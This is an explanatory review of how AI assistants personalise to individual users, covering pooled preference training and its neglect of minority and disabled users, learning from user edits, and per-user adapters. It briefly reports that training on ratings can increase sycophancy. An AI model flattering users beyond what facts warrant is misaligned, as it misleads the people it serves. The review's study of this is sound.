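# How AI assistants learn an individual user's style, and how they fail users who differ from the average

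## What a generic assistant is and what it can learn about one person

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, a system that learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. A generic assistant behaves the same way towards everyone who sends it the same request. Personalisation means using information about one user to change an assistant's behaviour. Few big commercial assistants are still purely generic. According to *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all now have some form of memory, a feature that stores information from earlier conversations and supplies it in later ones. But developers train the underlying model for everybody, on the judgements of many people. How well this shared model serves someone, and how much it improves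 with information about them, depends heavily on who they are.

### One request, three readers

Suppose three colleagues each upload the same forty-page report and type "summarise this". A manager wants three lines. An analyst wants every figure and caveat. An auditor, who is blind, uses a screen reader (software that reads the screen aloud) and cannot use a table. A generic assistant gives all three much the same summary, perhaps five paragraphs and a table. It is too long for the manager and not detailed enough for the analyst, and the auditor cannot get the numbers because they are in the table.

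The manager and the analyst differ in preference, which is what a user would choose between possible responses. The auditor has an access need, a condition a response must meet for the user to be able to use it at all. A manager who gets five paragraphs loses a minute, but a summary that puts its figures in a table the auditor can't read has failed, even if the prose around it is good. Even interfaces built for screen readers can have this problem. A participant in *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) complained that the plain-text "accessible view" in the coding assistant Copilot sometimes presented tables in ways that were hard to interpret.

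A preference for short answers can be an access need as well as a matter of taste. Blind participants in *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) said they listen in sequence and cannot skim, so they had to replay sections of long, unstructured answers to find the steps they needed. The manager and the auditor might therefore both ask for shorter answers, but for different reasons. A record that says "likes brevity" for both does not capture the auditor's access need.

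Style, by contrast, is the set of recurring choices in how a person writes or speaks, such as length, vocabulary, tone and mix of languages. An assistant can often infer preferences from style. Participants in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), a study of workplace messages, generally liked replies that sounded like themselves, but some picked blander wording, which one described as the "corporate thing to do". How people write is also a poor guide to what they want to read. The analyst, for example, may type in short fragments but want a ten-page answer.

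A user's habits are weaker evidence still, because people regularly do things they would not defend. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a student who keeps asking for direct answers. An assistant that adapts to this habit will supply them, while one that adapts to the student's goal of learning the subject might offer hints instead.

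An atypical user is someone whose preferences, needs, speech or movement are rare in the data developers used to build the assistant. Because this depends on the data, the same person can be atypical for one assistant and typical for another.

### What an assistant can learn from

Instructions are the most direct signal. "Three lines, no tables" leaves the assistant little to infer, but the user has to think of saying it and, if the assistant has no memory, has to type it again next time.

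Ratings are clear but very scarce. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant, against 10,337 cases of a user repeating a question and 4,773 of a user rephrasing one. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found a similar pattern among 372 software developers who used a coding assistant over nine weeks. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6 per cent of turns, while roughly two thirds of conversations contained a follow-up message that might signal satisfaction or annoyance. Training on ratings can also increase sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant, because people tend to reward agreement.

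Follow-up messages are plentiful but hard to interpret. Someone who rephrases a question may have received a bad answer or asked a bad question. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes such feedback as useful for understanding users but noisy as a training signal.

An assistant can learn more from one edit than from one past document, because a user who corrects a draft shows both what was wrong and what would have been right. A past document shows only what was right. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having a language model attempt the user's writing task, compare its attempt with what the user wrote, and describe the differences as preferences. The method assumes that a person's preferences explain how that person writes, which is reasonable for an email sent under the user's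 name but less so for a summary the user will read.

Finally there is conversation history, which contains a bit of everything, including a good deal that concerns other people or fictional ones.

### Where the learning can be kept

An assistant needs somewhere to put what it has learned, and each place has its price.

- **A profile** is a text summary of a user that the system places in the model's input. It is easy to inspect, but the model has to process it again with every request: in an experiment by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, prompting with user information consumed 38 times more tokens (the word fragments that models process) than fine-tuned models did.
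- **Retrieved examples** are past documents or exchanges that the system looks up when they seem relevant. The result is only as good as the search, which, as Ziems and colleagues point out, may match on shared keywords and miss what the user needs. A new user has nothing to look up.
- **An adapter** is a small set of extra parameters trained for one user while the main model stays fixed. It needs a training run and enough data for each person, and "small" is relative: one standard configuration takes 4.19 million parameters per user.

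Recent methods reduce the training needed for each new user. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) describes a second network that generates an adapter directly from a user's profile, with no training run for the new user. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) fit just eight numbers per user and share all other components across users. Both methods shift the training into one large run on data from many other people, so they rely on the new user resembling some of them.

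### How pooled training decides for everyone

The shared model gets its manners largely from preference pairs. A developer shows someone two responses to the same request, A and B, and records which one the person prefers. From many such records the developer fits a reward model, a model that predicts with a number how much people will like a response. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

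P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for A and B. The predicted chance of choosing A depends only on the difference between them. It is one half when they are equal and approaches one as r_A rises further above r_B. In pooled training, the developer fits one model to many people's preferences, with no record of which person each preference came from.

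Now let 100 users compare a short summary, A, with a long one, B, and let 80 of them prefer the short one. Write d for the gap r_A − r_B. The best-fitting d is the one that makes the observed choices most probable, so it maximises

80 ln sigmoid(d) + 20 ln(1 − sigmoid(d)).

This peaks where sigmoid(d) = 0.8, which gives d = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The reward model correctly predicts an 80 per cent chance that a user picked at random will choose the short summary.

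The trouble comes when the developer trains the assistant to earn reward. The standard objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A weight called beta sets the size of the penalty, and the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/beta). If the short and long summaries start out equally likely, the trained assistant's odds in favour of the short one are

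e^(d/beta) = 4^(1/beta).

With beta at 1, the odds are 4 to 1, and the assistant matches the population's 80/20 split. With beta at 0.1, they are 4^10, or 1,048,576, to 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), the source of the 80/20 case, reports that developers typically set beta between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, the odds are a 61-digit number to 1. Without the penalty, the assistant always gives the top-scoring answer, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) discusses as "preference collapse".

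When the assistant mirrors the population, a random user gets the preferred length 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). At a beta of 0.1, this rises to 80 per cent. A developer who watches only the average will call that twelve-point gain progress, but the 20 users who wanted the long summary now get it about one time in a million, down from one in five.

Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the 20 votes reflect a real difference in preference. The same 80/20 split would arise if all 100 people leaned towards the short summary and each chose it eight times out of ten, and pooled data cannot distinguish the two cases. Developers tend to assume the second. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), they treat annotators as interchangeable and conflicting choices as noisy observations of one common truth. This is sometimes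 right. Raters in one widely used dataset disagree 37 per cent of the time, and Slocum and colleagues accept that much of this is probably random error. Favouring the majority removes such errors, but it also discards the preferences of people who really do differ.

Real assistants are less limited than the one in the example, because requests differ and give clues about what the user wants. An assistant trained on pooled data can learn that people who ask a certain kind of question tend to want a certain kind of answer. The analyst can also add "in full detail". But neither helps with a bare "summarise this", and only people whom the default does not suit have to add the extra words.

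### Individual or aggregated preferences

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that differences over length, formality or technical depth are legitimate, and that averaging them produces an "average user" who matches no real person particularly well. A user with minority preferences on several of these matters gets a model that is wrong for them on each one.

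If 60 per cent of users hold the majority view on each of three unrelated matters, an assistant that always sides with the majority gives only about 22 per cent of users (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) what they want on all three. Nearly four in five users are in the minority on at least one.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) also makes a simple formal argument by comparing two games. In the first, the player picks a response and then learns which user will judge it. In the second, the player learns who the user is before picking. Knowing the user first can never lower the expected score, provided the player knows what each user likes, and it raises the score whenever users disagree about which response is better. In the summary example, it raises the share of satisfied users from 80 to 100 per cent.

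*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43 under one scoring method and 0.04 under another. These figures probably overstate how much users disagree. Each user had submitted only about 59 queries, across some twenty models, and rankings fitted to so few votes would vary widely even if everyone had identical tastes.

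Gârbacea gives two replies to the objection that generic assistants are good enough because hundreds of millions of people use them. The first, that satisfied users have never seen the alternative, proves little, because it would support any untried improvement. The second, that overall satisfaction hides the people whom the majority's tastes do not suit, makes the same point as the pooled example, and it holds. Another worry is that personalisation would leave no common standard for holding an assistant accountable. The answer is to set bounds: tone, length and format may vary between users, but factual accuracy and safety may not.

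Shared training arguably supplies most of what any user needs. The manager, the analyst and the auditor all need an assistant that reads the report correctly, finds what is important in it and does not invent figures. Data about the auditor does not teach a model to do that. The theory of Barreto and colleagues also implies that when users' tastes agree, a model that ignores who is asking will generally need fewer examples to reach the same accuracy as one that takes the user into account.

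There is also evidence for this reply. Sui and colleagues trained separate adapters for different users and found that 32 directions learned from some users' adapters, 0.8 per cent of the available dimensions, captured between 54 and 68 per cent of the changes in other users' adapters. This measures overlap between parameters, and the remaining changes could still be the ones a particular user cares about. When Kirk and colleagues tested tailored models with real people, adapting to the individual improved only marginally on pooled training with a diverse population. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), human judges rated personalised answers no better than generic ones in 54.6 per cent of cases. Language models serving as judges rated the personalised answers much more favourably, which is a reason for caution about the many studies that rely on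 simulated users, meaning language models instructed to play a user.

Both sides can be right, because most of these results are averages. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, split the results by how common a person's preferences are. They measured how often various reward models correctly predicted which of two responses a user would prefer, on a benchmark of different preference styles:

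| Reward model | All users | Minority styles | Majority styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, no user information | 72% | 31% | 79% |
| VPL (personalised) | 70% | 31% | 77% |
| GPO (personalised) | 72% | 34% | 78% |
| P-RLHF (personalised) | 77% | 70% | 78% |
| PAFO (personalised, with extra training on minority groups) | 78% | 74% | 79% |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so 31 per cent is much worse than chance. The pooled model has learned the majority's taste and applies it to people with the opposite taste. P-RLHF scores five points higher than the pooled model overall, with no gain for the majority and a 38-point gain for the minority. Information about the individual helps people who differ from the training data far more than people who resemble it, if the method manages to use it. VPL and GPO also take information about the user as input, but minority users fared about as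 badly with them as with the pooled model.

### Miscalibration, drift and poor fit

An assistant that tries to adapt to one person can fail in at least three separate ways, and they call for different repairs.

Miscalibration means applying what was learned about a user more confidently, more widely or more cautiously than the evidence warrants. Zhang and colleagues had a language model extract lasting facts about users from their real conversations and asked people to check them. Of 1,225 doubtful inferences, 53.9 per cent were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from a single translation request that the user "is learning French". Another 16.1 per cent confused the task with the person, as when the model attributed five years of marketing experience to a user because of a fictional cover letter. A correct inference can also be applied too widely. *EXACT* (2026) examines one person's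 choices between summaries and finds that the preferred attributes shift with the topic, so a rule that is true of that person on some subjects is false on others. A related fault is leakage across contexts, where the assistant uses information given for one purpose in a context where it does not belong. Excessive caution, where the assistant fails to use a relevant fact it has stored, gets less attention.

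Drift is a growing gap between the user and the assistant's picture of the user, which may once have been accurate. For example, a beginner who needed every term explained becomes competent and finds the explanations tiresome. Ziems and colleagues observe that current methods mostly treat personalisation as a static task and that it is hard to tell a passing interest from a lasting change.

Poor fit, the failure in the table's minority column, occurs when developers build a system from data about people unlike the user. The system serves that user badly from the first request, before it has learned anything about them.

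These failures can look identical from the outside. Suppose the auditor asks for a summary and again gets a table. The profile may mention the screen reader, but the assistant applied that only to spreadsheets, which is miscalibration. Or the auditor may have switched from software that could handle tables to software that can't, which is drift, and updating the profile will fix it. Or the assistant may have the right information and produce plain text, but the text is unusable too because its developers never tested its output with a screen reader, a problem that better memory won't fix.

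## Learning a writer's preferences from edits

Users who plan to send a draft have to fix it first, so an assistant can learn from their edits without asking them for extra work. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to do this that later work either builds on or disputes. In its framework, PRELUDE, the assistant writes a draft, the user edits it, and the assistant describes a preference that would explain the edit. The assistant stores this description with the task it came from and retrieves it for similar tasks.

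The language model itself does not change. Fine-tuning a copy for each of millions of users would be expensive and might invalidate the safety testing that developers did on the original.

### How CIPHER works

PRELUDE scores an assistant by how much editing it causes. The measure is edit distance, or Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the text the user ends up with. Gao and colleagues count tokens, but whole words are easier to follow. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i words of the draft and the first j words of the edited text. Then D(i, 0) = i, D(0, j) = j, and otherwise

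D(i, j) = min( D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + m )

where m is 0 if the two words at those positions match and 1 if they differ. The three terms correspond to deleting a word, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one. The aim is to keep the sum of the distances over all tasks as low as possible.

CIPHER is the algorithm that Gao and colleagues wrote for this. For each task it goes through these steps:

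1. It turns the new task, such as the notes for an email, into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its content) and finds the k most similar stored tasks. Gao and colleagues tried k = 1 and k = 5.
2. If k is more than 1, a language model merges the preferences stored with those tasks into one short description.
3. The assistant writes a draft with this description in its prompt.
4. The user edits the draft, and CIPHER computes the edit distance.
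5. If the distance is within a set tolerance, CIPHER keeps the description it used. If not, it shows a language model the draft and the edited text and asks what preference explains the change.
6. It stores the result with the task's vector.

Step 5 includes a tolerance because a model that has to explain a nearly empty edit will output that the user has no preference, when the draft already matched the user's preferences.

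PRELUDE makes the strong assumption that a hidden preference drives every edit, so it doesn't account for edits made for other reasons. It allows the preference to differ from one kind of task to another, but the experiments leave out preferences that change over time.

### Three emails

Suppose an analyst called Priya uses CIPHER with k = 5 and a tolerance of two words.

| Email | Draft | What Priya sends | Distance in words |
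|---|---|---|---|
| 1, to a colleague | Dear Tom, I hope you are well. The meeting is now on Thursday. Kind regards, Priya | Hi Tom, The meeting is now on Thursday. Priya | 8 |
| 2, to a colleague | Hi Lena, The review is on Tuesday. Priya | Hi Lena, The review is on Wednesday at ten in room 4. Priya | 6 |
| 3, to a director | Hi Dr Okafor, The review on Wednesday at ten in room 4 found two errors. Priya | Dear Dr Okafor, The review found two errors. Kind regards, Priya | 10 |

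In the first email, the writer replaces "Dear" and deletes seven words of pleasantries. The model reasonably infers "informal greeting, no pleasantries, no sign-off", and the second draft follows that preference.

Priya changes the second draft because the review has moved, which her notes did not mention. She has no complaint about the draft's style, so the assistant should learn nothing about style from this edit. But six words exceed the tolerance, so CIPHER asks the model what the edit reveals about her taste in writing and formatting. The model has to give an answer, which might well be "prefers exact times and places". If she had changed only the day, the distance would have been 1, and CIPHER would have avoided a false lesson only because the edit was short enough to fall within the tolerance.

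For the third email, CIPHER merges both stored preferences. Priya deletes seven words giving a time and place, and restores the formal greeting and sign-off. CIPHER can now store "formal greeting and closing" with this task, which should improve the next email to a director if the search matches on the recipient and not on the word "review". Priya made 24 word changes across the three emails. Six corrected a fact and another seven removed text that resulted from the false lesson, so more than half were unrelated to how she likes to write.

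CIPHER's prompt creates another difficulty for a user like Priya. It instructs the model to "only recommend those preferences that are widely used", which is odd for a method meant to learn what is particular to one person.

### Results with a simulated user

Gao and colleagues ran CIPHER on 200 documents to summarise and 200 sets of notes to turn into emails. GPT-4 played the user, with a fixed preference for each kind of document. For example, emails about personal problems had to be informal, conversational and short, with no closing, while milestone reports to superiors needed a professional greeting and closing. The assistant was never told which kind of document it had. GPT-4 first judged whether each draft met the preference, then edited only those that did not. Without this check, it rewrote even drafts that already met the preference.

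On emails, the simulated user's edits totalled 31,103 tokens with an assistant that learned nothing and 8,391 with the best version of CIPHER, a reduction of 73 per cent. With an assistant that knew the true preference, they totalled 1,851. On summaries, CIPHER's reduction was 31 per cent. Another method inferred a single preference from the first five edits and applied it to everything. On summaries, this led to 65,218 tokens of edits, compared with 48,269 for no learning, so applying a correct lesson too widely can increase the editing a user has to do.

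People played only a small part in Gao and colleagues' study. Three of them edited 20 outputs, but the researchers told them which style to prefer, so nobody edited to their own taste. The more recent *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes training the model itself on edits, and it also relies on simulated users for its tests.

Edit distance is also a rough measure of whether a draft suits someone. In *PREDICT*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024) had a model summarise an article about hot dogs twice as a haiku and once as a plain sentence. The two haiku were 17 edits apart, but one of them was 16 edits from the plain sentence. By this measure, the plain sentence would suit a user who wanted that haiku slightly better than the other haiku would.

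### The same task with simulated and human editors

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of PRELUDE twice, first with a language model as the user and then with people.

For the simulation they took 20 short Wikipedia articles. GPT-4o summarised each one, and GPT-4o also played an editor who had to make the summary suit one of four audiences: young children watching television, a high-school class, managers and chief executives, or young adults on social media. An editor kept the same audience throughout, so Gröner and Chiou could leave out CIPHER's search for similar tasks. They compared three ways of drafting:

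- **Baseline:** the model summarises each article and uses nothing from earlier edits.
- **In-context learning:** the prompt contains the last five pairs of draft and edited text, and the model has to pick up the pattern itself.
- **Rolling preferences:** the system keeps one running list of preferences in words and revises it after every edit.

Three runs for each combination produced 720 summaries. The researchers scored each summary by edit distance and by BERTScore, which estimates how close two texts are in meaning. The two measures agreed almost perfectly.

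Both learning methods beat the baseline after a single edit, but neither improved significantly from the second summary to the twentieth. For managers, the baseline did about as well as the learning methods, apparently because GPT-4o's ordinary summary is close to what a manager simulated by GPT-4o prefers. This is a risk when the same model writes the summaries and simulates the users.

For the human experiment, Gröner and Chiou cut the work to ten summaries and two audiences, children and managers, and gave each person one audience and one drafting method. They recruited 76 adults in the United States, 60 through the paid-research site Prolific and 16 from a pool of students, and 64 finished. They then dropped 18 people who had taken less than five minutes, which is not enough to read the instructions and ten summaries, and another 16 who had left the first summary unchanged. Of the remaining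 30, nine had the baseline, thirteen had in-context learning and eight had rolling preferences.

The second exclusion is more debatable. It assumes that the first draft always needed editing, because no method had learned anything yet. Participants rated the drafts more than 22 points higher (out of 100) for managers than for children, so someone writing for managers could reasonably have left the first draft unedited. Gröner and Chiou reran the analysis with those 16 people included, and the comparison between the methods came out the same.

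Neither the baseline nor in-context learning improved significantly between the first summary and the last. Rolling preferences did (p = 0.003), but Gröner and Chiou rightly distrust the result. All eight people in that group seemed to have only cut sentences, with little or no rephrasing. The score also rises when editors get tired and make fewer changes, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean they were more satisfied. This method also took longer to load, and the exclusions affected its group most, so the people who stayed may have been those who cared least about the task.

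They conclude that the learning methods brought no benefit, which is a little too strong. Thirteen people are too few to rule out a modest gain from in-context learning, the methods were simplified, and the participants were writing for an assigned audience rather than to their own taste. The evidence against using simulated editors is stronger. Their summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, against 88 for people's, and their style was more extreme and more consistent, which made it easier to learn. Participants' own ratings of the drafts also correlated only weakly with BERTScore (0.37) and edit distance (−0.32). These results are consistent with the marginal gain that Kirk and colleagues found when they tested tailored models on real people.

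The rolling list could contain the note "the user shortened the summary significantly", yet later summaries came out no shorter, because the note gave no length and the model writing the next summary saw only the list and the new article. Without the old draft or the edited one, it could not tell how long the summary had been or should be. One participant cut a summary of Google's NotebookLM from 82 words to 35, and the system inferred a "preference for brevity". "About 35 words" would have given the next draft a target length. CIPHER had a similar problem. Gao and colleagues reviewed its failures by hand and found that the model often failed to infer that the user wanted brief texts or short sentences.

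### Text that people leave alone

The model inferred eleven preferences from the NotebookLM edit, including some about things the participant did not change. One was "lack of imagery or figurative language", even though the audience was children watching television and the instructions asked for something exciting and fun. The draft had no imagery and the participant had not added any. The prompt had told the model to infer preferences from the changes the user had "made (or not made)".

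This is open to the anchoring objection that Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had raised against PRELUDE. People who start from a draft edit it only until it is acceptable, so the result stays closer to the draft than what they would have written on their own. An assistant that treats everything they left unchanged as approved will attribute its own habits to them.

In the example in *PREDICT*, again about hot dogs, an assistant wrongly guesses that the user likes questions and answers, and drafts its summary that way. The user, again a language model, wants a style for young children. It edits the draft to use simpler words and adds "yummy", but keeps the questions. When the same simulated user writes a summary from scratch, it includes no questions. An assistant that learned from the edited version would take the remaining questions as evidence that its guess was right.

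Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues compare the assistant's attempt with a text the user wrote independently, so the user's writing isn't anchored to the assistant's draft. But Gröner and Chiou point out that this removes most of the reason for having an assistant, because the user has to write everything.

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measured how far people stay anchored to a model's draft when they edit it. The 81 participants worked on texts where a personal voice matters, such as wedding vows and apology letters, writing some alone and editing a model's draft for others. According to a program that compares writing styles, editing moved the drafts towards each writer's own style, but the edited texts stayed closer to the model's. They were also more like other people's edited texts than like the same writer's unaided work. Yet the writers rated their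 edited and unaided texts as equally representative of themselves. The true difference in style between edited and unaided texts may be smaller than the measured one, because each person wrote them for different tasks.

This matters less if the assistant only needs to learn what a person will accept, which is a kind of preference. Edits can be fair evidence of that even when they are poor evidence of the person's style. If Priya is content with a sentence she left alone, an assistant that writes such sentences again saves her work, which is what PRELUDE rewards. In the Maryland experiment, 58 of the 81 participants said they would rather edit a draft in future than write alone or use the draft unedited.

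Even when users accept a draft, they may not approve of it. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes people who often found the AI's first draft poor, made only small changes to it and were still satisfied. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants who reworked a suggestion in their own words often kept its central framing. An assistant that studied only their wording would miss that the idea had come from the AI.

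Anchoring probably harms atypical users more, because the draft starts further from what they would have written. Some of Baumler and colleagues' participants had to change American spelling to British or add religious language to a eulogy. An assistant that learns from edits will record anything such writers are too tired to fix as a preference.

### Deciding which lessons to keep

Edits like Priya's second one are common. Participants in the Maryland experiment reported correcting facts in about 31 per cent of the documents they edited, even though the drafts used details they had supplied. The share may be higher in medicine. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,000 patient visits for which an AI had drafted the clinical note. It estimates that over 45 per cent of the notes clinicians edited contain at least one change that nothing in the model's input supports,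 such as a finding the doctor never said aloud.

A model trained on unsupported edits learns to make unsupported statements. Jeong and colleagues trained three small models on edited hospital discharge summaries. GPT-5.5 had generated the edits from summaries written by clinicians. All three models covered more of what clinicians record, but they also made more unsupported statements, and one model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. When the researchers reversed the unsupported edits before training, the models kept most of the gain in coverage and lost little accuracy.

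Jeong and colleagues also tried to separate edits that any clinician would want from those that reflect one clinician's habits, such as bullet points or a particular way of abbreviating. Their automatic labels matched the experts' majority view in only 13 of 25 cases, and the experts themselves were unanimous in only 16. Because the researchers were improving a shared model, their strictest filter removed the personal edits. An assistant for one clinician would need to keep those edits, which the software was worst at recognising.

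Another approach is to test each lesson against more than one text. PREDICT splits a preference into its parts and has a language model score each part against several of the user's texts, from −2 (strongly contradicts) to +2 (strongly confirms). It drops any part whose average is below 0.25. Priya's supposed taste for exact times and places might score 0 on her first email, +2 on the second and −2 on the third, so PREDICT would drop this false lesson because its average is 0. "No sign-off" might score +2, +2 and −2, an average of about 0.67, so it would stay, although it is wrong for emails to directors. Averaging can remove accidental patterns, but it doesn't identify where a real preference applies. In tests with simulated users, this check improved emails by 1.6 points and summaries by 5.2, on a scale from no knowledge of the user (0) to perfect knowledge (100).

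Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Keep*, train a model to decide which of a user's preferences to store. Their system, SkillGrain, breaks the user's comments into single rules and marks each as reusable or as tied to the current request. Only reusable rules go into the user's stored instructions. During training, the model gets separate credit for stating a rule correctly and for deciding correctly whether to keep it. It also loses credit for carrying over details from an old request: one name or fact halves that part of the score, and two reduce it to a quarter.

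On five writing tasks, SkillGrain beat the best alternative by 1.1 to 1.6 points out of 100, depending on the model. When the same procedure was given as a prompt, without training, the largest of the three models scored 77.2, compared with 77.0 with no stored instructions, and the two smaller models scored lower than they did with none. Telling a small model to sort lasting preferences from passing ones is apparently not enough. These models had at most four billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial assistant has, and a language model wrote the comments they learned from.

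The choice is much easier when the user explains a correction, which Priya did not do. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for coding assistants, whose users say things like "clean temporary files before finishing". The system uses the user's words to decide whether a request should last, and whether it covers all work or one project. It does not store instructions meant for a single task, and it leaves a rule inactive if the meaning is unclear.

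Assistants sometimes fail to act on a lesson even when it is well chosen. Zhou and colleagues took corrections from real coding sessions and tested six models on 19 later tasks, with 29 checks of whether the models followed the corrections. The models passed 31.6 per cent of the checks with no record of the corrections, 42.5 per cent with Mem0, a general-purpose memory system, and 54 per cent with only the relevant rules in the prompt. They sometimes repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it. The pass rate reached 70.1 per cent when each rule came with a test that the system ran on the assistant's work.

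## Training a small add-on model on one person's documents

Many people have years of reports, papers and emails that they wrote without an AI draft. An assistant that learns from these avoids the anchoring problem with edits. *Small Is Enough* (Chakravorty, 2026) describes one such system, InMyStyle, which trains an adapter on one person's documents and then uses it to rewrite AI-edited paragraphs to sound more like that person.

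### How a low-rank adapter works

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, and its layers multiply these lists by large tables of weights, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method behind InMyStyle, leaves each matrix W as it is and adds the product of two small matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

The rank r is both the number of rows in A and the number of columns in B, and α is a fixed setting for the adapter's strength.

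A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a typical size in models with seven or eight billion parameters, contains 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, which InMyStyle uses, A is 8 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 8, so the adapter adds 65,536 weights, or 0.39 per cent of the original number. Adapting 64 such matrices gives the 4.19 million parameters per user mentioned earlier.

A reduces the 4,096 numbers that enter the layer to eight, and B expands those eight into 4,096 corrections to the layer's output. So the adapter can change the output in only eight independent directions. That would be far too few to teach a model English, but the original model can already write it, and one person's habits may need only modest shifts. Removing A and B restores the original model, so many users can share it.

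### Turning finished paragraphs into training pairs

To learn rewriting, the adapter needs pairs: an AI-edited paragraph, and the same paragraph as the user would have written it. Hardly anyone has such pairs, and writing hundreds of them would be a lot of work. InMyStyle makes them backwards:

1. It extracts the text of the user's documents and discards tables, captions, formulas and other fragments, which leaves paragraphs of ordinary prose.
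2. Three small language models from different developers each rewrite every paragraph while trying to keep its meaning.
3. With a probability of 0.5, the system makes a rewrite sound more like a machine, for instance by changing "use" to "utilize" or adding a stock phrase. With a probability of 0.3, it drops a few words and sometimes swaps letters.
4. The adapter receives the machine version and learns to produce the user's original.

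Suppose the user once wrote "We use a hash to check each record." One of the models might turn this into "Furthermore, a hash is utilized in order to verify each record." The adapter is trained to turn the second sentence back into the first. This is harder than making good prose sound like a machine wrote it, which any language model can do. Nobody needs to label anything, because the user's own sentence is the right answer.

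Using three models matters because an adapter trained on the output of only one would mostly learn to undo that model's quirks. The training scores the adapter only on the user's words because it would otherwise learn to write the machine version too.

The helper models have only three or four billion parameters, so they can run on the user's computer, and the documents never have to leave it. Chakravorty trained the adapters on a laptop with a powerful graphics processor. Training took about ten minutes for the smallest model and 68 minutes for the largest.

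### Results for one author

Chakravorty tested InMyStyle on a single author, using about 36 scientific papers from 2012 to 2025. The papers yielded 487 paragraphs, or very roughly 140,000 words. Pairing each paragraph with three rewrites gave 1,461 pairs. Chakravorty trained four adapters, for models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and tested them on 219 pairs from 73 paragraphs that did not appear in the training data in any version.

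| Measure | How it works | Result across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved meaning | BERTScore between the rewrite and the machine version it started from | 0.92–0.94 |
| Closeness to the original | BERTScore between the rewrite and the author's paragraph | 0.88–0.89 |
| Authorship | Probability that the author wrote it, according to a classifier | 0.51–0.53 |
| AI wording | Average reduction in listed words and phrases | 0.45–0.55 |
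| Style statistics | Movement towards the author's averages for sentence length, punctuation and similar features | About 0 |

The adapters removed roughly half of the listed AI wording but showed little sign of recovering the author's personal style. The authorship classifier rated the rewrites about as likely to be machine-written as to be the author's. It was also trained only to separate this author's paragraphs from machine versions of them, so even a high score might just mean that the text sounded human. The style statistics could hardly have shown an improvement, because they mostly reflected paragraph length, which the rewrites barely changed. Chakravorty accepts that the adapters mainly made the text more natural.

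All four models scored between 0.689 and 0.695 on a weighted combination of the five measures, the basis for the title's claim that small is enough. But a program that returned its input unchanged would earn 0.35 from three of the measures, before counting authorship or closeness to the original. Size did appear to matter when five commercial language models rated how AI-written the paragraphs seemed, from 0 to 10. The average rating fell from 6.24 for the smallest of the four models to 4.45 for the largest. The author's originals averaged 3.47 and the machine versions 6.85.

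The InMyStyle study doesn't compare its results with prompting by examples, or even with the same models without an adapter, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from training on this author. Baumler and colleagues checked for this in their editing experiment by comparing each edited text with the writer's own unaided writing and with other participants'. Editing moved the text further towards the writer's own style than towards anyone else's, so people were doing more than making it sound generally human. InMyStyle needs the same test with several authors.

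### Adapters compared with examples in the prompt

Other researchers have compared training with prompting, with conflicting results. Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, trained separate adapters for thousands of users on seven tasks. The adapters improved on the generic model by an average of 1.07 per cent. Putting four of the user's past documents in the prompt improved on it by 14.92 per cent, and doing both by 15.98 per cent. The experiment's 37,560 adapters took up about 18 terabytes, nearly half a gigabyte each.

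Most of this advantage for retrieved documents has little to do with style. One of the largest gains was in predicting which paper a researcher would cite, where accuracy rose from 50 to 67 per cent because past papers reveal a person's subject. The gain was much smaller for rewriting tweets. Retrieval raised the ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words the output shares with what the user wrote, from 0.449 to 0.461, while the adapters left it at 0.449.

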